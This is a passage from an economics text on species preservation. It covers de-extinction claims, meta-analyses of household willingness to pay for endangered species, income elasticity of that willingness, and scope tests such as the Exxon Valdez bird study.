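Without that support, the safe minimum standard is an ethical and political choice about who should bear the burden of proof. It calls for saving a species unless someone shows that the cost is intolerable, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires someone to show that the species is worth its cost. The standard does not define "intolerable", and Bishop treated the limit as a question of fairness between generations, which economics alone cannot settle. Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues (1998), in *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach*, studied endangered fishes in the Colorado and Virgin River systems and concluded that the legal framework of the US Endangered Species Act is consistent with the standard.

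### De-extinction

All of these arguments assume that extinction is permanent. Colossal Biosciences, a company in Dallas, disputes this. In 2025 it announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a North American predator, by editing the genes of grey wolves. NPR's *Colossal Biosciences breeds controversy while trying to revive mammoths* (2026) describes how the company next plans to edit Asian elephant cells to match important mammoth genes, make cloned embryos and implant them in elephants. In March 2026 the company predicted a first birth in about two years. The Los Angeles Times' *Are dodos and mammoths coming back from extinction?* (2026) reports that the company has also hatched 26 chicks in an artificial eggshell, as a step towards reviving the moa, a giant flightless bird.

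Many biologists reject the company's description of its work. Nield (2026), in *Here's Why The Dire Wolf Really Wasn't Brought Back From Extinction*, reports an argument in *Biology Letters* that such methods fall short of de-extinction. The company itself describes its future mammoth as a cold-resistant elephant with the mammoth's core traits. Dotson (2026), in *Why the controversy over de-extinction risks missing the point*, writes that a team working on the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, hopes to produce "something like" the lost animal.

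An approximate copy may weaken the case for waiting, depending on what people wanted from the original. In the marsh example, suppose the government could drain the land now and restore both marsh and plant later if the plant proved useful. Draining now would be the better plan only if the restored marsh were worth more than $80 million after paying for the restoration. A copy with half the original's $120 million value would not be good enough even if restoration were free. A drug company that needs one gene might find a copy, or a stored DNA sequence, as good as the original, but the copy might be worth nothing to someone who values the survival of a lineage unbroken for millions of years.

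Restoration also requires DNA from the lost species, which nobody can store if the species dies out before anyone has collected a specimen. Fisher and Krutilla noted that most endangered species were still undiscovered. Paul Knoepfler, a biologist at the University of California, Davis, worries that excitement about de-extinction may endanger living animals for the sake of hypothetical ones. In the marsh example, a government that drained the land in the mistaken belief that it could later restore everything would end up, on average, $10 million worse off than if it had waited.

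## Pooled survey estimates of what people would pay for a species

A drug company would pay almost nothing to keep most species in existence, but households say they would pay more. Economists have collected over a hundred survey estimates of how much households would pay. Because the estimates come from different animals, countries and questionnaires, economists combine them by meta-analysis, which treats each estimate as one data point in a regression on features of the species and the survey. One use is benefit transfer, in which an agency that cannot afford a new survey predicts willingness to pay (WTP) for a species from surveys about others.

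### The main meta-analyses

In *Economic benefits of rare and endangered species*, Loomis and White (1996) pooled 38 estimates from 20 American studies of 18 species. Annual WTP per household ranged from $6 for the striped shiner, a small fish, to $95 for the northern spotted owl and its old-growth forest, or about $8 to $130 in 2006 dollars. WTP was higher for larger changes in population, for one-off payments, among visitors, and for marine mammals and birds. These factors explained over half of the variation. Loomis and White also noted that even the most expensive rescue effort of the time, for the spotted owl, cost each household much less than households said it was worth to them.

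In *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species*, Richardson and Loomis (2009) added 11 studies, for a total of 31 studies and 67 estimates, all from American surveys between 1983 and 2001. They fitted linear and logarithmic regressions. They report average annual payments for 17 species or groups of species, and the median of those averages is $36 in 2006 dollars.

Tuan and Lindhjem's *Meta-analysis of nature conservation values in Asia & Oceania* (2008) pooled 124 estimates from 16 contingent valuation studies of endangered species. It used a random-effects regression to allow for likely similarities between estimates from the same study. Mean WTP was $73 a year in 2006 dollars, adjusted for differences in price levels. Other things being equal, WTP for mammals was nearly five times that for most other species, while WTP for sea turtles was less than half as much,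 which Tuan and Lindhjem found puzzling. Survey methods explained 40 per cent of the variation in WTP, and the type of animal explained only another 14 per cent.

Later work combined rich and poor countries. *Deriving a Benefit Transfer Function for Threatened and Endangered Species* (2018), from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences, used about 85 estimates from 52 studies, mainly to examine how a species' appeal and extinction risk interact. *The worth of wildlife* (Subroy, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2019) analysed 109 estimates from 47 studies in 19 countries, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It converted all payments to a single present sum, which averaged $414 per household in 2016 dollars. Co-author David Pannell gives the range as $1 to $4,400 in Pannell Discussions' *The worth of wildlife*. A later Australian survey of 12 species found a median of $60 a year,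 with values from $7 for the boggomoss snail to $129 for the numbat, a striped marsupial and Western Australia's animal emblem. Pannell Discussions (2022) describes these results as broadly consistent with the pooled ones.

### Values for nine species

The table gives Richardson and Loomis's figures for nine animals, in 2006 dollars per household.

| Species | Payment | Average WTP | Range of estimates |
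|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback whale | One-off | $240 | One estimate |
| Hawaiian monk seal | One-off | $166 | One estimate |
| Grey wolf | One-off | $61 | $22 to $162 |
| Spotted owls | Annual | $65 | $39 to $130 |
| Whooping crane | Annual | $56 | $44 to $69 |
| Bald eagle | Annual | $39 | $21 to $45 |
| Grey whale | Annual | $35 | $24 to $46 |
| Riverside fairy shrimp | Annual | $28 | One estimate |
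| Striped shiner | Annual | $8 | One estimate |

These figures come from surveys that asked different people about different outcomes, so they do not rank the animals by how much people care about them. The figure for the fairy shrimp, a tiny crustacean, is close to the grey whale's, but it comes from 242 households in Orange County, California, who considered a tax to save a local species from extinction, whereas the surveys that focused on the grey whale asked about increasing its numbers. The bald eagle has a second average of $297, more than seven times the one in the table, from a survey that asked visitors to an eagle reserve in Washington State about a one-off payment to quadruple the population.

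In a survey about removing dams on the Elwha River in Washington to restore its salmon, distance from the river made less difference than one might expect. Households in the surrounding county said they would pay $80 a year, those across the state $98, and those across the United States $92. Most of the national sample would presumably never fish there, so the result fits the idea that existence value does not depend on use.

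### The sums as a share of income

For a household with an income of $50,000, Richardson and Loomis's median of $36 a year is 0.07 per cent of income. Tuan and Lindhjem's mean of $73 is a larger share, about 0.6 per cent, because the average household income in their data was $11,700. That share is probably too high, since most of their estimates were monthly payments multiplied by twelve, and people may not do this multiplication when they answer. The $414 in Subroy and colleagues' analysis is a single payment, equivalent at 5 per cent interest to about $21 a year for ever, which is less than either of the other figures.

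Respondents therefore typically say they would pay between 0.05 per cent and a little over 0.5 per cent of annual income for one species. Even this adds up to a great deal of money across a country. Pannell points out that $414 from each household would justify budgets vastly larger than what Australia spends on the recovery of threatened species.

An analyst cannot add up these estimates to price a programme for the whole US endangered species list, because each estimate is for one species while all the others stay as they are. In late 2018, 2,336 species were on the list or under review for it, according to Choices, an American magazine on agricultural and resource economics. At $36 each, saving them all would cost every household about $84,000 a year, which is more than many households earn.

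### Charisma and threat

Economists call a species charismatic if it is large, familiar and appealing, as elephants and pandas are. Pannell reports an average WTP of $572 for charismatic species and $106 for the rest. These averages are not adjusted for other differences between the surveys, which may explain part of the gap. Richardson and Loomis allowed for some of these differences in their preferred logarithmic models and still found that WTP was 2.1 to 2.8 times as high for charismatic species.

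It is uncertain how much more people would pay for a charismatic species. Richardson and Loomis found no significant effect of charisma when they included all their variables, and they left it out of their preferred linear model. They classed no fish as charismatic but many of the other animals in their data as charismatic, so it is hard to separate the effect of charisma from the effect of not being a fish. Lewis, Layton and Perez-Garcia, in *A Meta Analysis of Willingness to Pay Studies*, estimated 38 plausible models instead of choosing one. Charismatic species attracted significantly higher WTP in the logarithmic models but not in the linear ones. It seems safe to say that people would pay more for an owl than for a shiner, but not how many times more. Choices argues that if American officials considered WTP when deciding which species to list, the list would become increasingly skewed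 towards animals such as the spotted owl and the bald eagle.

Threat status also matters in most of the analyses. Subroy and colleagues found significantly higher WTP for threatened species. The Swedish group separated endangered species from those in the less serious category, which American law calls "threatened". Compared with uncharismatic threatened species, WTP was about twice as high for charismatic species in either category and three times as high for uncharismatic endangered species. The data included only seven uncharismatic endangered species and only four uncharismatic threatened ones (among them a giant earthworm and the water vole), so the more cautious conclusion is that either appeal or serious danger can raise WTP. Richardson and Loomis found no significant difference between the two categories in the roughly half of their studies that told respondents the species' status.

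Coloured photographs, which one might expect to help an attractive animal, had no significant effect in Subroy and colleagues' analysis.

### Population change, payment schedule and visitors

Richardson and Loomis's preferred model for benefit transfer has the form

ln WTP = *a* + 0.870 ln *S* + 1.256*V* + 1.024*C* + …,

where *S* is the percentage change in population that the survey offered, *V* is 1 for visitors and 0 for other households, *C* is 1 for charismatic species and 0 for others, and the remaining terms describe the type of animal and the survey. If *S* doubles, WTP rises by a factor of 2^0.870, or about 1.8. On this evidence, people respond strongly to how much of a population a programme would save.

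The model compares answers from different surveys. Surveys that offer a larger change may also differ in the animal, the people questioned or the form of payment, and the regression can adjust only for differences that the researchers recorded. It also treats a 100 per cent gain and the avoidance of a 100 per cent loss as changes of the same size, although the first doubles a population and the second prevents extinction.

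A controlled test compares answers about two amounts of the same good within one study. In one of the pooled studies, Loomis and Larson asked Californians what they would pay to increase the grey whale population by 50 per cent and by 100 per cent. Households said they would pay $23.65 for the smaller increase and $26.53 for the larger, a rise of 12 per cent, while visitors' answers rose by 19 per cent. The regression would have predicted a rise of about 83 per cent. This difference shows that the pooled coefficient is no substitute for a controlled test, though one study of whales cannot settle how people respond to numbers in general.

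The Swedish group and Lewis and colleagues both found higher willingness to pay in surveys that used a tax than in those that used some kinds of voluntary payment. Those surveys also differed in other ways, so the form of payment may not explain the difference.

People also seem to give little weight to how often they would have to pay. In Richardson and Loomis's linear model, one-off payments are only about $51 higher than annual ones. Ten annual payments of $36 would be worth about $278 today at 5 per cent interest, whereas the one-off payment in the model is about $87. Respondents may have expected the annual payments to stop after two or three years, but Tuan and Lindhjem found a similar pattern within a single year. Among the studies in their wider data on nature conservation that reported respondents' incomes, monthly answers multiplied by twelve came to about four times as much as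 yearly answers. This suggests that many people choose an amount that feels reasonable for one payment and do not work out the total.

Visitors say they would pay more than people who stay at home, about 3.5 times as much in Richardson and Loomis's model and 2.5 times as much in the Swedish one. For an endangered bald eagle population in a rich country, the Swedish group's formula predicts $149 a year from a visitor and $60 from a resident. Visitors get some use from the animals, so the lower figure is the better guide to existence value. WTP also rises with income. Jacobsen and Hanley (2008) pooled 145 estimates from 46 studies to examine that relationship in *Are there income effects on global willingness to pay for biodiversity conservation?*

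### Weak surveys and selective evidence

A meta-analysis cannot correct flaws in the surveys it pools. Pannell complains that an "amazing number" of them did not describe the baseline, such as how likely the species was to die out without the programme. Many used questions about "protecting" a species that did not specify the threat or how effective the protection would be. His team had to exclude many studies because of these and other weaknesses.

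Researchers also choose which species to study. Of the 92 species in the Swedish group's review, 37 were mammals and only four were invertebrates. The group considered only animals, so these estimates can't be used to infer what people would pay for a plant species. Most surveys concern charismatic species, so an average over the studied species probably overstates WTP for a species picked at random.

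Selective publication is harder to assess. Tuan and Lindhjem warn that it may bias the estimates, but do not know in which direction. Published studies in their wider data gave somewhat lower values than unpublished ones, although the difference was not significant. The estimates also depend on what the analysts excluded. Tuan and Lindhjem removed negative and extreme estimates before fitting their models, and the Swedish group dropped one study because it distorted the results.

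These problems limit the accuracy of benefit transfer, the use of existing estimates in place of a new survey. Richardson and Loomis's model missed the original estimates by an average of 34 per cent for annual payments and 45 per cent for one-off payments. They tested it on the same data they had used to fit it, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it is. Subroy and colleagues' average error was 17 per cent on their own data but 48 per cent on estimates they had held back. With an error of 48 per cent, an agency might predict $52 or $148 for a species when a new survey would produce an estimate of $100. This may be accurate enough to rule out a project whose costs are ten times the benefits, but not to decide on one whose costs and benefits are close.

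### Fat tails

Many of the pooled estimates are means, and a few yes votes at very high costs can dominate a mean. Economists call this problem fat tails: the share of yes votes stays high as the cost rises instead of falling towards zero. Parsons and Myers studied it by surveying 1,382 people in New Jersey and Delaware about the red knot, a shorebird that stops at Delaware Bay on its migration between South America and the Arctic. Respondents voted on a programme to stabilise the population, at a one-off tax of between $25 and $10,000. Only 12 per cent had heard of the bird, yet 23 per cent of those who faced the $10,000 tax voted for it.

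Parsons and Myers then calculated what the mean would have been if the highest tax they proposed had been lower. They assumed each voter would pay no more than the tax he or she had accepted.

| Highest tax in the survey | Share voting yes at that tax | Mean WTP |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 41% | $102 |
| $1,000 | 25% | $327 |
| $3,000 | 38% | $897 |
| $10,000 | 23% | $2,254 |

The median was $89 in every case. Parsons and Myers found the higher means hard to believe, since $2,254 per household would imply a value of $400,000 or more for each additional bird. Some respondents may not have believed the stated tax. About a third of those who faced the $10,000 tax expected to pay less, and the mean fell to $1,508 when Parsons and Myers replaced the stated taxes with the amounts people expected to pay. Giving less weight to people who were unsure of their vote reduced it to $1,030. Parsons and Myers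 regard fat tails as a symptom of hypothetical bias.

The red knot survey was unusual mainly because it asked about such high taxes. Parsons and Myers reviewed 86 contingent valuation studies of all kinds and found that in about 60 per cent of them, at least a fifth of respondents accepted the highest cost in some version of the survey. Asking about higher costs might have produced much larger means in those studies. Neither Richardson and Loomis nor Tuan and Lindhjem included the highest cost among their variables, so their regressions cannot correct for it. In the red knot survey, the median WTP was 0.1 per cent of respondents' average income of $82,033, and the highest mean was 2.7 per cent.

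## How willingness to pay for species changes with income

A household with an income of $50,000 and a willingness to pay (WTP) of $40 for the whales is offering 0.08 per cent of its income. If its income doubled, it would probably offer more, but perhaps not twice as much. The income elasticity of WTP is the percentage change in WTP for a one per cent change in income. With *y* for income,

*e* = (∂WTP/∂*y*) × (*y*/WTP).

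At an elasticity of 1, the household would offer $80 after its income doubled, the same share of income as before. At 0.5, it would offer about $57, and the share would fall to 0.057 per cent.

### Luxuries in fixed supply

Surveys rarely find that richer people offer a larger share of their income to protect whales, although many people think of nature protection as a luxury. Economists define a luxury as a good with an income elasticity of demand above 1, meaning that demand for it rises proportionately more than income. The economist Daniel McFadden took the low elasticities found in surveys as evidence against contingent valuation.

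Flores and Carson's *The Relationship between the Income Elasticities of Demand and Willingness to Pay* (1995), a draft of an article published in 1997, explains why a luxury can have a WTP elasticity below 1. A rich person may want far more loaves of bread than a poor person without being willing to pay far more for any one loaf. The income elasticity of demand measures how the number of loaves people buy at a given price changes with their income. In a whale survey, everyone in the country gets the same whale population, so only the amount each person would pay for it can differ.

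Flores and Carson connect the two elasticities through the virtual price, which is the price at which someone free to buy whales would choose exactly the number that the public programme provides. When that person gets richer, they would want more whales at the old price, so the virtual price has to rise until they want only the fixed number again. With a single public good,

income elasticity of the virtual price = *ηS*/*σ*.

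Here *η* is the income elasticity of demand, and *σ* is the percentage by which the desired number of whales falls when their price rises by one per cent and the person is compensated for the rise. *S* is the share of ordinary purchases in a full budget that also counts the whales at their virtual price.

Suppose *η* is 1.5, which makes whales a luxury, *S* is 0.8 and *σ* is 2. A 10 per cent rise in income adds 8 per cent to the full budget, so the person would want 12 per cent more whales at the old price. A 6 per cent rise in the virtual price cancels this increase, so the income elasticity of the virtual price is 0.6. WTP for a whole programme is the sum of the virtual prices of successive small improvements, so its income elasticity will usually be similar.

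Flores and Carson expect WTP elasticities to usually be below 1, mainly because *S* is always less than 1 and falls as people receive more public goods. But the result also depends on *σ*: if *σ* were 1 in this example, the elasticity of WTP would be 1.2. With several public goods, the elasticity of WTP can take any value, even a negative one, whatever the elasticity of demand. A low figure is therefore weak evidence about whether people treat nature as a luxury. It is also weak evidence against surveys, since Flores and Carson report that estimates from travel costs tend to be below 1 too.

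The two elasticities are easy to confuse. In the abstract of their 2008 working paper, Jacobsen and Hanley wrote that the income elasticity "of demand" was less than one, although they explained the difference in the paper itself. The abstract of the version published in 2009 refers to the elasticity of willingness to pay.

### Estimates of the elasticity

In 1996 Kriström and Riera examined surveys from several European countries and found that the elasticity was nearly always below 1. But most environmental improvements bring people some direct benefit, and concern for a distant species might respond differently to income. Jacobsen and Hanley therefore limited their 46 studies to habitats and species for which existence value seemed to play a major part, and excluded surveys of visitors alone.

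Jacobsen and Hanley obtained an elasticity of 0.38, both for respondents' own income and for their country's GDP per person, from regressions with no other explanatory variables. When they allowed for continent, habitat, question format and other differences between the surveys, neither measure of income had a statistically significant effect. When they controlled for only the two influential survey features, income was significant at the weaker 10 per cent level. The evidence that WTP rises with income is therefore stronger than the evidence that the elasticity is 0.38.

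Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, used a much larger pool of 735 estimates from 396 contingent valuation studies in 74 countries. They matched each sample's mean WTP with its mean income, and allowed for differences in the survey, the payment and the type of benefit. Their central estimate of the income elasticity is 0.59 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.72). An earlier working paper, *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital Values*, used 861 estimates and put the elasticity at about 0.8.

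Besides wildlife, the pool includes studies of clean air, flood protection and renewable electricity, which Drupp and colleagues counted as climate protection. For the 343 estimates involving biodiversity, the elasticity was 0.77, about twice Jacobsen and Hanley's figure. Part of the gap may come from the choice of control variables. When Drupp and colleagues removed nearly all the controls from their main model, its estimate fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

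The table gives some of their results for parts of the data, with approximate 95 per cent ranges calculated from the standard errors.

| Estimates included | Elasticity | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity | 0.77 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| Europe | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.07 |
| Africa | 0.80 | 0.47 to 1.13 |
| Asia | 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.50 |
| North America | 0.86 | −0.55 to 2.27 |
| Surveys up to 2010 | 0.65 | 0.43 to 0.87 |
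| Surveys from 2011 to 2021 | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.73 |
| Poorest quarter of samples | 0.67 | 0.43 to 0.91 |
| Richest quarter of samples | 1.91 | 0.85 to 2.97 |

The last row is the main evidence that the elasticity might exceed 1 among rich people, but it is hard to know how seriously to take it. The richer half of the samples as a whole had an elasticity of only 0.71, and incomes vary less within a quarter of the data, so other differences between the surveys can more easily distort the estimate. The goods valued may also have differed between rich and poor countries. Drupp and colleagues conclude only that there is some evidence the elasticity rises with income.

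Barbier, Czajkowski and Hanley (2017), in *Is the income elasticity of the willingness to pay for pollution control constant?*, found a similar rise in a survey of several countries around the Baltic Sea. The survey asked about reducing eutrophication, the excess of nutrients that feeds algae. The elasticity was 0.1 to 0.2 for people on low incomes and 0.6 to 0.7 for people on high incomes, so here it stayed below 1. This comparison is cleaner than the one between rich and poor samples in a meta-analysis because all the respondents considered the same problem.

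### Comparisons within countries, across countries and over time

In a survey within one country, rich and poor respondents value the same programme, but their incomes are often measured badly. People choose a broad income band, may not know whether to deduct tax, and may leave out what others in the household earn. These errors tend to hide a real effect of income. Jacobsen and Hanley pooled 145 estimates, and the effect of income within the survey was significant for 56, insignificant for 39 and unspecified for the other 50. Felix Schläpfer has suggested that income effects are also weak because the costs named in a survey pull everyone's answers towards the same figures. Drupp and colleagues know of no clear test of this idea, but if it is right, the true income elasticity is higher than the survey estimates.

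Comparisons between countries cover a wider range of incomes and use averages, which smooth out many individual errors. But the countries differ in their wildlife, institutions and survey questions. Jacobsen and Hanley acknowledge that their pooled studies range from elephants in Sri Lanka to wetlands in Norfolk. They also found that GDP per person predicted WTP as well as respondents' own incomes did, and suggest that the wealth of the whole society may be what matters. If so, a person who becomes rich in a poor country might raise their offer by less than people do when their whole country grows richer.

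Tastes, education, survey methods and the condition of nature all change over time along with income. Drupp and colleagues report that average WTP is fairly stable when researchers repeat a survey within five years, but not over longer periods. Few such studies exist, and they were not designed to measure the effect of income. Forecasts of what richer generations will pay therefore usually use an income elasticity estimated by comparing people or countries at roughly the same date.

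### The share of income that people offer

If the elasticity is constant, WTP equals *ky*ᵉ, where *k* is a constant. Dividing by income gives the share that a person offers:

WTP/*y* = *ky*ᵉ⁻¹.

When *e* is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the sum rises with income while the share falls. The table shows what happens to the household willing to pay $40 if its income rises a hundredfold, from $50,000 to $5 million.

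| Elasticity | WTP multiplied by | New WTP | New share as a percentage of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 5.75 | $230 | 6% |
| 0.59 | 15 | $605 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 40 | $1,592 | 40% |
| 1 | 100 | $4,000 | 100% |

The household's offer differs about sevenfold depending on whether the elasticity is Jacobsen and Hanley's estimate or the 0.8 in the working paper. An elasticity of 1.91 would raise the offer to about $264,000, or 5 per cent of income. But an elasticity above 1 cannot hold at every income, because at 1.91 a household about 2,500 times as rich as at the start would offer more than its entire income.

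Whether the sum or the share matters more depends on how the cost of protection changes with income. If removing fishing nets costs the same however rich the country becomes, growth makes the programme easier to afford at any positive elasticity. If protection means leaving land undeveloped, and the land's commercial value grows in step with income, WTP with an elasticity below 1 will fall further behind the cost as income grows.

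The formula also applies only to one fixed programme. Someone with $5 million might offer only $230 for the whales, but also pay for turtles, forests and many other things that they could not afford before. Their total spending on nature could then grow as a share of their income even though the share offered for each programme falls. Surveys about single programmes cannot show whether this happens.

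The surveys also don't cover incomes anywhere near $5 million. The average income in Drupp and colleagues' data was about $38,000, with a standard deviation of $27,000, and each observation was the average of a sample that might contain very few rich people. All the respondents were also human, with human needs and tastes, so projecting the results to an agent vastly richer than any person would require assumptions that these data cannot test.

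### Growing scarcity

So far the amount of nature has stayed the same while incomes rose. In practice, nature has been declining as economies grow, which should make what remains more valuable. Drupp and colleagues estimate the change in its relative price, meaning the amount of ordinary goods that people would give up for one more unit of nature. In their model this price rises each year by

*e* × (*g*꜀ − *g*ₙ),

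where *g*꜀ is the growth rate of ordinary consumption and *g*ₙ that of nature. From 1993 to 2016, GDP per person grew by 1.82 per cent a year. For nature they averaged five indicators, covering forest area, wild animal populations, extinction risk, air quality and the remaining room for global warming below 2°C. The average fell by 1.01 per cent a year. The difference is 2.83 percentage points, and multiplying it by the elasticity of 0.59 gives a price rise of about 1.7 per cent a year. At that rate, a benefit worth $40 today would be worth about $66 in 30 years.

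Governments that hold such values constant will therefore understate the benefits of preservation. The World Bank's accounts of national wealth hold constant the value of recreation, habitat and other non-timber benefits of forests. Drupp and colleagues calculate that allowing for their rising price would increase the value of these benefits over a century by about 40 per cent. The Netherlands already assumes that the price of ecosystem services in general rises by 1 per cent a year.

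Scarcity offsets much of the fall in the share of income that people would offer for one unit of nature. With an elasticity of 0.59 and a constant stock of nature, that share would drop by about half over a century of growth at these rates. If nature continued to decline, the share would drop by only about 14 per cent, and at any elasticity above 0.64 it would rise. Drupp and colleagues' confidence interval includes values on both sides of 0.64.

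However, fewer units would be left, and in the same model the value of all remaining nature would fall to about 31 per cent of its former share of income. An elasticity below 1 implies that ordinary goods are fairly good substitutes for nature, so the higher price of each unit does not make up for the units lost. This conclusion depends on the assumption that substitution is equally easy at every level of scarcity.

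Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in an earlier version of *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, also consider a critical level of nature that people cannot do without. The formula then multiplies *g*ₙ by *N*/(*N* − *N*₀), where *N* is the present level of nature and *N*₀ the critical one. If *N* is 100 and *N*₀ is 80, the multiplier is 5, and the relative price rises by about 4 per cent a year instead of 1.7. The rise becomes steeper as *N* falls towards *N*₀. Such a threshold makes sense for clean water or a stable climate, which people need to live. It adds little to the value of a species that nobody uses, such as the moss on its single mountainside, unless people consider its survival irreplaceable.

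## Tests of whether stated values rise with the number saved

A government choosing between a plan to save 300 whales and a more expensive plan to save 3,000 needs to know how much more its citizens would pay for the second. A scope test compares stated willingness to pay (WTP) for a smaller and a larger amount of the same good. Economists disagree about how often surveys pass such tests and how large an increase in WTP should count as passing.

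### External and internal tests

In an external test, researchers split respondents at random into groups and show each group only one amount. In an internal test, the same person values both amounts. If one group in the whale survey is given only the figure of 300 whales and the other only 3,000, nobody can adjust an answer to fit the other number. Someone who sees both can tell that the answer for 3,000 ought to be higher, and may raise it just to be consistent. Kahneman argued that economists had overlooked scope insensitivity because their tests were internal.

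External tests are also statistically harder to pass, because people's answers vary widely for reasons unrelated to whales, such as income or attitudes to taxes. Much of this variation cancels out when the same person answers twice, but it can hide a real difference between two groups.

Carson reports that stated values almost always rise in internal tests, and he doubts that respondents' desire to be consistent fully explains this. He cites Michael Hanemann's survey about Mono Lake in California, which asked respondents to value three successive increases in the water level. They were willing to pay more for the second increase than for the first, but much less for the third, which would have toppled many of the lake's limestone towers and driven out some species. Respondents had evidently considered the effects of the extra water.

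A failed external test can also have more than one explanation. Shoppers usually see small and large versions of a product side by side, but respondents who are asked only about 300 whales may not know whether that is a lot. Their answers may then match those of a group asked about 3,000, even if everyone would prefer to save more whales.

### The bird study

The best-known external test came out of the litigation over the *Exxon Valdez* spill. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that polluters could owe compensation for lost non-use value wherever it could be reliably measured, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 extended the same principle to oil spills. Exxon expected the authorities to base a large claim on a survey, so it hired economists to investigate the method. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reported experiments by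 a team at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina.

In a preface to the 2010 edition, William Desvousges recalls that the idea came from a newspaper article reporting that more birds had died in waste-oil ponds in the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of the United States, than in the spill. He thought the ponds would make a simple and less emotional subject, and expected the survey to pass. His co-author Kevin Boyle writes in the foreword that the team chose its research topics without pressure or guidance from Exxon. However, in thanking Exxon, Desvousges mentions "invaluable guidance and comments on all aspects of the research".

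The questionnaire explained that migrating waterfowl die when they land in the ponds. It then proposed a federal regulation requiring the owners to cover the ponds with wire netting, which consumers would pay for through higher prices for oil products. The team recruited 1,205 adults at two shopping malls near Atlanta, chosen so that the answers would mostly reflect non-use value. Respondents wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in how many deaths the nets would prevent, which each version also gave as a share of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl.

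| Deaths prevented each year | Share of population, as described | Answers analysed | Mean WTP | Median WTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

No two groups differed by a statistically significant amount. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that contingent valuation could not measure non-use value accurately enough for damage claims.

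Scope elasticity, the percentage change in WTP for a one per cent change in the amount offered, puts the result in a single number. For two amounts *Q₁* and *Q₂*, it is

scope elasticity = ln(WTP₂/WTP₁) / ln(*Q₂*/*Q₁*).

An elasticity of 1 means that WTP rises in proportion to the number of birds saved, and 0 means that it does not rise at all. Between 2,000 and 200,000 birds, the elasticity is ln(88/80)/ln(100), or about 0.02, so saving ten times as many birds would raise WTP by about 5 per cent. This estimate is imprecise because the answers varied so much, and the published standard deviations imply a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.05 to 0.10. Even at the top of that range, saving a hundred times as many birds would raise WTP by only a little over half.

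A second experiment, with 1,607 respondents, compared a plan to limit the damage from small oil spills with a plan that covered large spills as well. Willingness to pay was again no higher for the broader plan. Among respondents who named their own figure, it was higher for the plan that covered only small spills.

### Objections to the bird study

Carson criticises how the team collected its answers. Respondents filled in the questionnaire by themselves at a shopping mall, many of them were young, and their characteristics did little to explain what they said they would pay. He also notes that a few very large answers strongly influenced the means. In the oil-spill experiment, the larger plan would have prevented 75 per cent of the damage from big spills, while both plans would have prevented 90 per cent of the damage from small ones. Respondents may therefore have thought the larger plan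 less likely to work.

Another weakness of the scenario was that all three versions described the same nets over the same kind of pond, so the number of birds did not affect the cost of the nets. In pretests, respondents often tried to estimate what a policy would cost instead of what it was worth to them. The final questionnaire stressed in bold type that it was important to know what protecting the birds was worth to the respondent. But anyone who still estimated the cost had no reason to give a higher figure for 200,000 birds than for 2,000.

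The percentages may also have made the three numbers seem similar. Respondents who cared only about the population's survival could have considered all three losses harmless, but those who cared about each bird had no such reason to ignore a hundredfold difference in deaths.

When Carson reanalysed the data after trimming the most extreme answers, he found a statistically significant rise of about $8.50 for each additional percentage point of the population saved. This supports the survey method only weakly, because the trimmed figures imply a scope elasticity of only about 0.07 and the trimmed means still do not rise at every step. Carson himself says the bird study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity, if one accepts a quick survey in a shopping mall.

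Schkade and Payne, also working for Exxon, gave the bird questionnaire to people who spoke their thoughts aloud as they answered. The mean answers were $84, $62 and $122 for the three numbers of birds. With only about 29 people in each group, Schkade and Payne found no significant difference using a test for differences of any kind. Carson tested specifically for a rise, using the logarithm of WTP, and found one significant at the 5 per cent level. His equation implies that WTP roughly doubles when the number of birds rises a hundredfold, an elasticity of about 0.15.

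### The NOAA panel and the dispute among economists

The panel led by Arrow and Solow reported to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency responsible for writing the rules on damage claims under the 1990 act. The *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) listed faults that would lead the panel to judge a survey's findings "unreliable". One was "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" (quoted in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016). According to Desvousges, the bird study was one of the few the panel mentioned, and it influenced the panel's demand for scope tests on independent samples.

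The panel cautiously supported contingent valuation and recommended the yes/no vote as the best way to ask about WTP. Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993), in *Contingent valuation: the wrong tool to measure passive-use losses*, objected that too many people vote yes at implausible prices. In the oil-spill experiment, 34 per cent of those asked whether they would pay $1,000 a year said yes, but only about 3 per cent named a figure that high when asked an open-ended question.

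The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman wanted to abandon contingent valuation for both damage claims and cost-benefit analysis. Their 1994 paper, *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, argued that the method had failed when tested, and that supporters blamed each failure on a poor survey without producing successful tests of their own. Carson and Hanemann replied that the failures did come from poor surveys and that many successful tests already existed. Both sides had worked on the *Exxon Valdez* case, Hausman for Exxon and Carson and Hanemann on the survey for Alaska. Diamond had testified for oil and chemical companies. Litigation delayed outside scrutiny of the Alaska survey, which did not appear in a journal until Carson, Mitchell and colleagues published *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* in 2003, fourteen years after the spill.

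### Carson's review of scope tests

In his 1997 review, Carson searched for studies in which separate groups had valued different amounts of a good. He lists 31 with a significant scope effect, including 19 in which he considered non-use value important. Most of these studies were designed to compare different versions of a project, not to test contingent valuation. He accepted results at the 10 per cent significance level, which is lenient, but most were significant at 5 per cent and many at 0.1 per cent, so chance cannot plausibly explain the whole list.

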